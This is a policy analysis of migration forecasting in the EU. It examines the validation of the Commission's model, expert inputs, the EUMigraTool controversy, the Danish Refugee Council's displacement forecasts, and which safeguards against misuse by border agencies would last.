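The distances follow from the average errors that Bosco and colleagues report for all 32 periods. They counted an outcome inside the range as an error of zero and measured any other outcome from the nearest edge of the range. On the Western Balkan route, the average error was 4,936. Since 19 of the 32 errors were zero, the other 13 must have averaged about 12,200. Bosco and colleagues describe the misses as never significantly large, but a miss of that size might be significant for a country on the route.

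Measuring error from the nearest edge of the forecast range makes a forecast look more accurate. Suppose the range is 20,000 to 30,000 and 33,000 people cross. The error is 3,000 from the edge but 8,000 from the middle. Widening the range to 15,000 to 35,000 would cut the first error to zero without making the forecast more informative. The reported errors, which average 0.5 to 4 per cent, are therefore not comparable with those of models that give a single figure. The summary results also do not include the width of the ranges.

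The 32 periods provide much less evidence than 32 separate years would, because each shares 11 of its 12 months with the next. Only three full, separate years fit into the 43 months, and one unusual summer affects up to a dozen results. The forecast range also has no stated probability, so it is unclear whether 19 out of 32 outcomes within it is a good result. If officials read the minimum and maximum as the limits of what could happen, 13 outcomes outside them is a poor result.

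Many of the misses on the two routes with the weakest forecasts were underestimates. On the West African route, crossings after 2020 were up to a hundred times higher than before, and the model underestimated them even with the class at 1. On the Western Balkan route, where forecasts were also too low, crossings more than doubled in 2021 and rose by another 136 per cent in 2022, to over 4.7 times the 2020 level. This kind of systematic bias occurs after a change that is absent from past data, and here it made the forecasts too low in the years when planners most needed warning.

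### Where the test classes came from

The largest weakness of the validation is that no analyst took part in it. Bosco and colleagues calculated the class for each test period from the crossings that actually occurred. To imitate human imprecision, they then averaged the monthly classes over each half-year. If the true classes from January to June were 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, the model received 0.67 for all six months.

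The model therefore had information about the outcome that no forecaster could have had, much like a language model trained on later news. In early 2023, for example, political changes in Tunisia pushed crossings on the Central Mediterranean route to new highs. The class for that period already reflected the surge, which an analyst in January 2023 would have had to foresee.

Bosco and colleagues state that they assumed the experts' input to be more or less adequate, and they accept that analysts mostly draw on past and present developments and may miss future shocks. The validation estimates how accurate the model would be if analysts judged the average level of each half-year correctly, but it provides no evidence on whether they can.

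The validation was also easier than real use because its training data ran up to the month before each test year, while the Commission's forecasters must use data that are two or three months old.

Bosco and colleagues also varied the class to see how much it mattered. In one version they rounded each half-year's average to 0, 0.5 or 1. In another they gave the model the exact class for every month. The number of outcomes inside the range, out of 32, changed as follows:

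| Route | Half-year average | Rounded average | Exact monthly class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 | 25 | 31 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 | 23 | 26 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 | 31 | 32 |
| Western Balkans | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| West African | 20 | 19 | 23 |

They conclude that the model is robust to moderate changes in the class everywhere except the Western Balkans. Rounding the class to the nearest half moves it by at most 0.25, but there it cut the number of successes from 19 to 10 and more than doubled the average error, from 4,936 to 11,085. Rounding may be closer to real practice than the half-year average, since the team chose three classes to make the analysts' task easy.

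It is not clear why the Western Balkan route reacted so strongly. The networks had only nine past months in class 0.5 to learn from, but the Eastern Mediterranean has only six and did better with rounded classes. Even the exact monthly classes produced only 18 successes on the Western Balkan route, so better analysts alone would not fix the forecast there.

Rounding is a mild error, and nobody tested the more serious one of entering 0 when the true class turns out to be 1, which would leave a country without beds. The validation also does not compare the neural networks with a simple benchmark. Because the class already describes the level of crossings, analysts could forecast July by averaging past Julys in the same class. If the neural networks do not clearly beat this average, their accuracy comes from the class, and the Commission could use the average instead, which anyone can check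 in a spreadsheet.

Allowing classes above 1 improved the West African results from 20 to 26 out of 32. But Bosco and colleagues chose the new maximum, 1.2, for a period whose outcomes they knew. In a real forecast, someone would have to choose between 1.2 and 1.5 before the surge, with no past data on what either number means.

### Who checks the class

At least two groups of people shape the class. Experts at bodies such as Frontex, the EU's asylum agency and its diplomatic service describe their expectations in words, and someone then summarises these and turns them into a number. The second step attracts less attention, but "some increase likely" could reasonably become 0.2 or 0.5, and on the Western Balkan route a difference of less than 0.3 halved the model's success.

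The Commission tested the method with the EU Migration Preparedness and Crisis Blueprint Network, in which EU bodies share information about migration and try to anticipate it. This gives experts a chance to object, but it is not an independent check because the network's exchanges also feed into the projection. Bosco and colleagues describe how analysts should reason about a route, but they don't say who reviews the class or what happens when analysts disagree.

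The experts' employers also have a stake in the forecast. Frontex supplies the data and its own expectations, and it also runs border operations. It might prefer a high forecast, which would support a larger budget, or a low one, which would suggest that its operations work. These pressures may cancel out, but nobody can tell without a record of who expected what.

The class can be scored, which is a great advantage for oversight. Once Frontex publishes a month's figures, the formula gives the true class. With five routes and two half-years, each analyst would get ten scores a year, compared with one for an annual total. The scores would not be independent, since a war can affect several routes at once, but they would build up faster than almost any other evidence on annual forecasts.

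Suppose three analysts privately write down 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for the Central Mediterranean in the first half of 2027, and the modeller enters 0.3. If the true average is 0.67, two of the analysts were off by 0.17 and the modeller by 0.37. A few years of such results would show whose expectations deserve more weight, and whether the summary loses information the analysts had. The record should include the thresholds used, because each new year of data changes the standard deviations.

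The Commission could also measure how much the analysts contribute. Calculating forecast value added requires an unadjusted forecast, and none exists here because people intervene before the model runs. The team could create one by running the model with the class of the latest six months. For example, the unadjusted range for a route might be 38,000 to 43,000, and the range from the analysts' class 41,000 to 47,000. If 42,000 people crossed, both ranges would contain the outcome, so the analysts would have made no difference by this measure. If 46,000 crossed, only the analysts' range would contain it.

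Running the model with classes of 0, 0.5 and 1 would be just as useful before the decision. Officials could then see that a forecast of 41,000 to 47,000 depends on expecting moderate instability, and what the forecast would be if that expectation were wrong.

### The asylum agency's method

The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) involves people at a later stage, when national experts discuss the results the model has produced. Because the experts can see those results, one who knows that a country has just changed its registration procedure can point to the figure that looks wrong. In the Joint Research Centre's method, an analyst has to express the same knowledge as a class between 0 and 1 for a whole route.

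If the agency saves the model forecast, discussion after the event also lets analysts later calculate the experts' forecast value added. The Joint Research Centre's method instead mixes the experts' influence into the networks' output.

The disadvantage is that the model's figure may influence the experts before they have formed a view, as a machine's suggestions influenced even experienced radiologists. A group discussion can add to this bias if the others follow the first speaker or the largest country. National experts may also work for governments that gain or lose from the forecast. And a discussion can change the forecast by any amount, whereas the class limits people to one input.

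In the two retail field experiments, changing an algorithm's inputs worked better than overriding its decisions. This is weak evidence for having people intervene at the earlier stage, because neither experiment involved an annual forecast of something as unpredictable as migration.

The Commission could combine the two methods. Analysts could record their classes alone, the team could run the model with those classes and again with the latest six months' class, and national experts could then discuss both ranges. If the experts had new information, such as a planned border closure, they would return a class to the analysts instead of changing the total themselves. For the 2028 projection, due by 15 October 2027, the analysts would need to record their first classes no later than September to leave time for that discussion.

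## Whether migration should be forecast at all, and who may see the result

A correct forecast of boat arrivals can help a reception agency prepare beds or a coastguard turn the boats back, and a more accurate model would help both. Bias tests, adjustment logs and named owners do not address the problem of forecasts being used to turn boats back, because that problem does not come from an error in the forecast.

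In *Migration forecasting*, Angenendt and Koch (2024) describe how such forecasts can be used to prepare reception, adapt border security and plan aid. Adapting border security can mean sending more staff to register arrivals, so it isn't always harmful. But they warn that forecasts can increase fear, lead governments to close crossings to asylum seekers, or move aid money into border security. The developers of one EU-funded tool, the EUMigraTool, tried to limit it to humanitarian uses.

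### What the EUMigraTool predicted

The EUMigraTool came out of ITFLOWS, a research project that ran from 2020 to 2023. AlgorithmWatch's *ITFLOWS* lists 14 members, including universities, the Italian Red Cross and Oxfam Italia, and puts the EU's funding at about €4.9 million.

*Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support* (Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos, 2024) describes the tool's main model, which forecast how many asylum applications people from one country of origin would make in one EU country the following month. Software collected news headlines about the country of origin from the GDELT database, translated them into English and kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, measured what share of the news concerned each topic. A neural network then combined these shares with Eurostat's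 past counts of applications. Those counts arrive two to three months late, so any warning of recent changes had to come from the news.

The tool produced a range. For example, it might forecast that 100 to 150 people would arrive in Italy from Mali and that 60 per cent of them would be women, so a charity could prepare for 60 to 90 women.

The tool had two other parts. One simulated how people fleeing a conflict would spread among camps in neighbouring countries. Tschalaer and colleagues, who worked on the project's human rights assessment, note that this simulation can estimate the effect of closing a border. That estimate would help camp planners, but also a government deciding whether to close the border. The other part analysed Twitter posts to gauge attitudes to migrants in European countries.

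Seventeen non-governmental organisations (NGOs) helped design and test the tool. Some said a month's notice was enough to arrange interpreters and legal advice. Others could not respond that quickly, and the developers added forecasts for three to five months ahead.

The developers gave humanitarian groups access case by case but excluded policymakers, who received only a public report every six months. However, the project's own description named municipalities among the intended users. The Italian Red Cross also told the investigative outlet Disclose that the Italian authorities would use information from the tool to analyse migration routes (*Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence*, 2022).

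### How well it worked

Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos report hindcasts for seven countries of origin and eight destinations, or 56 pairs. For each pair they calculated the median relative error, the middle value when the percentage errors are ranked. They rated a median error of up to 20 per cent as very good and anything above 40 per cent as extremely poor. The model did well for pairs with very many applicants, but the researchers could not give a meaningful rating for pairs with almost none.

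The developers describe the tool as up to 80 per cent accurate, which is its best result rather than a typical one. The median also does not show how large the worst errors were, and these may well have occurred during the sudden surges for which charities most need warning. The developers call the model's performance consistent across two periods, but the second period of 52 months includes all 19 months of the first. They also report no comparison with a simple benchmark.

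The researchers considered checks on data quality unnecessary because the data came from trusted sources. That is a weak reason, given GDELT's gaps in countries with few news media. They also wanted to forecast irregular arrivals, but they lacked the data to validate such forecasts, so they forecast asylum applications instead.

A forecast can be misused against migrants even if it is inaccurate. Angenendt and Koch argue that governments often use figures mainly to justify decisions they have already made, and an inaccurate forecast can do that as well as an accurate one.

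### Ethical review inside the project

Disclose obtained two internal reports from 2021 in which the project's own experts warned that states might use the data to create "ghettos of migrants", and that telling residents about expected arrivals could increase hate speech. In September 2021 Alexandra Xanthaki, who had worked on the human rights assessment, publicly complained that the technical staff seemed to be ignoring it. The consortium later replied that the reports were only drafts.

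ITFLOWS also had an Independent Ethics Board of three outside academics. The board's second annual report, *GEN-Requirement No.6* (Mitrou, Fee and Poblet, 2022), describes two AI impact assessments of the tool. Ethics specialists at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, which coordinated the project, conducted them. The board examined the developers' answers and recommended changes.

After the first assessment, the board asked how the developers would reduce the risk of misuse. After the second, in the project's 22nd month, it found that users still had no guidance on avoiding or reporting bias. It called for an audit plan and told the developers that a disclaimer was an "insufficient" response to bias. It added that someone with no bad intentions can do significant harm by taking a wrong output literally.

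Even so, the board's overall evaluation was "very positive", and it credited the project with strong safeguards. Mitrou and colleagues describe their role as advising, reviewing and monitoring. They could question the developers, but they mention no power to stop a release. Most of their recommendations concerned the tool's design, which has little influence on what a government does with a forecast it receives. AlgorithmWatch reports that when the project asked the NGOs on its users board whether anyone could misuse the tool, for example to close borders, they all said yes.

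### The 2022 campaign

In 2022, 13 organisations and six researchers called on the project to withdraw the tool. In their *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium*, published by the digital rights group Access Now, they accepted that the developers had humanitarian aims but argued that the safeguards could not stop state authorities and EU agencies from using the forecasts to block people's journeys. In a separate statement, Access Now added that authorities could use the tool in breach of non-refoulement, the ban on returning people to a place where their rights are at risk.

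The signatories also argued that no safeguard could be enough. Monitoring might reduce the harm, but the project would still help build the infrastructure for predicting migration and make such prediction look legitimate. The ethics board and the campaigners disagreed partly because the board assessed one tool and its controls, while the campaigners assessed what the tool would contribute to European border policy.

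Their most fundamental objection was that a lack of information is not why Europe treats migrants badly. The EU's solidarity pool gives this some support, since a lack of forecasts did not cause its shortage of relocations. But the objection applies less well to a charity that wants to help and doesn't know how many interpreters to book.

The signatories also urged the project not to develop a system that EU law might soon prohibit, but the final AI Act neither prohibited such forecasts nor listed them as high-risk.

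The campaigners had some reason to worry about who was interested in the tool. Disclose reports that Frontex supplied data to ITFLOWS, followed it closely and in 2021 named it among the research projects with the most operational potential. The Italian Red Cross replied that the grant agreement named Frontex only as a source of open data. Cristina Blasi Casagran, the project's coordinator, insisted that nobody would misuse the software and said it would help allocate resources to new arrivals.

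### What became of the tool

The developers did not withdraw the tool in response to the campaign. They held validation exercises with NGOs in Spain in September 2022, Italy in February 2023 and Greece in June 2023. By the end of the project, the tool had reached level 6 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which was too low for full use, according to the project's final review.

The developers needed an organisation to run the EUMigraTool after their funding ended. In May 2022 they asked the Danish Refugee Council, a humanitarian NGO, to combine the tool with the council's own forecasting system. The council declined that December because it lacked capacity, according to Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos. Governments own most of the other migration forecasting tools, so merging with one of those would have given access to the users whom the developers had excluded. By December 2024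 the tool was on hold.

The campaigners got much of what they wanted, but the developers give no indication that the campaign caused this. The limit on users contributed by ruling out most of the organisations that could have paid for the tool, and the NGOs it was meant for did not take it over.

### The case for forecasting displacement

Alexander Kjærum, an analyst at the Danish Refugee Council, sat on the EUMigraTool's users board. He told Disclose there was a big risk that governments would use such information to "throw up more barbed wire". He builds forecasting models himself, mainly for places much closer to the conflicts people flee.

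Kjærum and Madsen (2025), in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, argue that aid agencies lose time by waiting for people to arrive. In early August 2017, the UN refugee agency rated its Bangladesh operation at medium risk of an emergency. Three weeks later, Rohingya refugees began arriving from Myanmar in huge numbers, and the agency had to import supplies because it had little emergency stock. Better forecasts might have helped, but an evaluation for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, judged that further arrivals had been predictable from the Rohingya's history, so the failure was partly one of planning.

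The refugee council's first model, Foresight, forecasts the number of displaced people from a country one to three years ahead. Kjærum and Madsen compared it with the planning figures in 123 humanitarian response plans. The plans' figures were off by 23 per cent on average and the model's forecasts by 19 per cent. In a larger set of tests, 60 per cent of the model's forecasts were too low.

The second model, AHEAD, makes forecasts for provinces or districts three to four months ahead. In 315 hindcasts for Burkina Faso, its average error was 15 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a forecast of no change. That is a skill of 1 − 15/21, or about 0.29.

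These errors are percentages of everyone displaced in a province, including people who arrived years ago, so the errors look small. If the number rises from 100,000 to 110,000, a forecast of no change is only 9 per cent too low, although it misses all 10,000 new arrivals. AHEAD is also least accurate when the need is greatest. Its average error was 34 per cent in the quarter of cases where displacement grew fastest, by more than 35 per cent in three months.

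The refugee council uses the model to decide when to act. If it acts whenever the model forecasts an increase of more than 1,200 people, the hindcasts suggest that its decision whether to act will be right in 69 per cent of cases. It will miss a real increase in 17 per cent and act unnecessarily in 14 per cent. With a threshold of 10,000, it would act in 12 per cent of cases and make the right decision in 90 per cent. Such large increases are rare, which makes the second result less impressive. The figures imply that they occurred in 2 to 22 per cent of cases, so never acting would have been right at least 78 per cent of the time.

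The refugee council therefore does not rely on the model alone. In Akobo, a town in South Sudan, a forecast of 1,000 more displaced people leads only to cheap steps that do little harm if the forecast is wrong, such as assessing needs. More costly or risky steps also require warning signs chosen by local peace committees. If people feel unsafe on the edge of town, the committees open talks between the communities. If killings, abductions and cattle raids increase there and young men start to mobilise, staff warn residents and bring in relief supplies.

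The refugee council's AHEAD programme covers seven countries and runs until December 2027, according to Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)*. Its uses depend on the conflict. In Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*, staff of the refugee council and its partners describe using it for peace work in parts of Ethiopia, safer transit between South Sudan and Uganda, and preparation for arrivals in Niger. There is still little evidence that people end up better off. Kjærum and Madsen expect benefits mainly because acting early has worked for droughts and floods.

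They also warn of misuse, since one side in a conflict may attack first if it obtains a forecast of displacement. Sharing forecasts with local authorities could help them prepare, but not where those authorities are fighting in the conflict.

### Which safeguards would last

A safeguard against misuse has to work after the people who designed it have left. The table compares six of them.

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it | After a change of government | If someone copies the model |
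|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | The operator or an independent committee | Lasts only if the operator can refuse the state | Fails |
| Coarse geography | The modellers | A new government can order more detail | Fails if the copier has detailed data |
| Permitted-use rules | Courts, if someone can prove misuse | A law lasts until repeal; an internal policy may not | A contract binds only those who signed it |
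| Publication | The operator, or parliament by law | Past forecasts stay public; new ones may stop | Unaffected, as it does not depend on secrecy |
| Participation of migrants | The operator, or a funder as a condition | A state operator can drop it | The copy lacks people's local knowledge |
| Refusal to build | Researchers and funders | A new government can order its own model | There is nothing to copy, but other models exist |

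Tschalaer and colleagues want an independent committee to decide who may use a migration forecasting tool and for how long. They would deny states and Frontex direct access to the data or the forecasts. Such a committee needs money and staff for as long as the tool is in use, but the EUMigraTool's funding lasted three years. A forecast is also very easy to leak because it can be as short as "100 to 150 people from Mali", which can be sent in a text message.

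A state may not need a leak to obtain such forecasts. The EUMigraTool's developers kept their code private, but they published their methods and used public data, so a capable agency could build something similar. The refugee council has put the code for its provincial model online, and WFP, the UN's food aid agency, is already testing that model in three countries. This use is welcome, but it also shows how easily another organisation can adopt a model.

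If no government may see migration forecasts, governments in the EU can't use them to prepare the housing they are legally required to give asylum seekers. ReliefWeb describes a World Bank model that forecasts refugee arrivals in Uganda four to six months ahead so that the government can build water points, clinics and classrooms. It would be more useful to share forecasts with reception agencies and withhold them from border forces, but this is hard to enforce where one ministry runs both.

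Removing geographical detail makes a forecast less useful for stopping people. A coastguard that wants to intercept a boat needs to know roughly where and when it will sail, and it can't learn either from a monthly total of asylum applications in Italy. But a national total is enough to justify closing a border or requiring visas from one nationality. Removing the detail also makes it harder to help people. Region B can't learn from a national forecast of 1,500 applications that it needs 500 places, and aid workers need to know which town to send relief supplies to.

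Rules on permitted use depend on someone discovering a breach and proving it. People whom guards push back at a border are unlikely to know that a forecast existed, let alone that it influenced the guards' orders. Tschalaer and colleagues found that very few people who sue EU bodies obtain compensation. They suggest using software licences to settle who is liable, and cite the common BSD 3-clause licence, which makes the user responsible for misuse. That licence protects the developers but does not forbid using the software for border control.

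Publishing a forecast gives charities and towns the same information as the border force, though it does not prevent misuse. The Danish Refugee Council publishes its worldwide forecasts, most recently in *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026), whereas the Commission restricted the figures in its first annual projection. A public forecast also makes it harder for a government to claim that arrivals took it by surprise. Tschalaer and colleagues suggest that a prediction, together with real-time evidence that people were in danger at sea, could support a claim that a state failed in its duty to rescue them. But anti-migrant groups can also read a public forecast, and publishing one in a war zone may endanger people. An operator there could delay or withhold local figures and still publish the model's past errors and a list of who has received its forecasts.

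Participation protects people only if it gives them some control over what happens. The Italian Red Cross interviewed 30 migrants for ITFLOWS, which made them a source of data. In Akobo, the peace committees chose the warning signs that must appear before the riskier steps begin. Someone who copied the model would not get the committees' knowledge. But local people are not neutral. In Akobo, the communities that supply the warnings are also parties to the conflict. Participation is harder still in Europe, because most of next year's asylum seekers have not arrived yet.

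Researchers don't need anyone's permission to refuse to build a tool, and the EU could have stopped the EUMigraTool by not funding it. But Angenendt and Koch report that both Frontex and the EU's asylum agency were developing forecasting models in 2024. If only humanitarian researchers refuse, border agencies will have forecasts that charities lack. The campaigners answer that every humanitarian project makes forecasting more respectable and so helps the border agencies. Nobody has measured that effect, and Frontex has its own budget and reasons to continue forecasting without that help.

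### Why critics expect the limits to fail

Critics can point out that Frontex has broken rules on personal data, which are much stricter than any rules on forecasts. Solomon (2025) reports that between 2016 and 2023 Frontex unlawfully passed data on more than 13,000 people to Europol, the EU's police agency. Some of the data came from interviews with migrants conducted without basic legal safeguards.

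Internal oversight did no better when Frontex wanted to expand its collection of personal data. Detektor (2022) reports that the agency's data protection officer repeatedly warned against the plan. The leadership, backed by the European Commission, tried to sideline the EU's data protection watchdogs and push the plan through. The head of the unit that could control the internal vetting reported directly to Frontex's director. An ethics board that can only advise would be in a weaker position than the data protection officer, whose role is based in law.

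These cases concern personal data, which a forecast of a total doesn't contain. That strengthens the critics' argument, because people have legal rights over their personal data if an agency misuses it, but no such rights over a forecast of a total. A promise about how a tool will be used is therefore a poor reason to build one that would be dangerous in a border force's hands. Researchers should refuse to build short-term forecasts of where boats will land unless a rescue service controls them and can keep them from the border force. A monthly forecast of asylum applications is different, because it helps reception agencies much more than it helps anyone trying to stop a boat.
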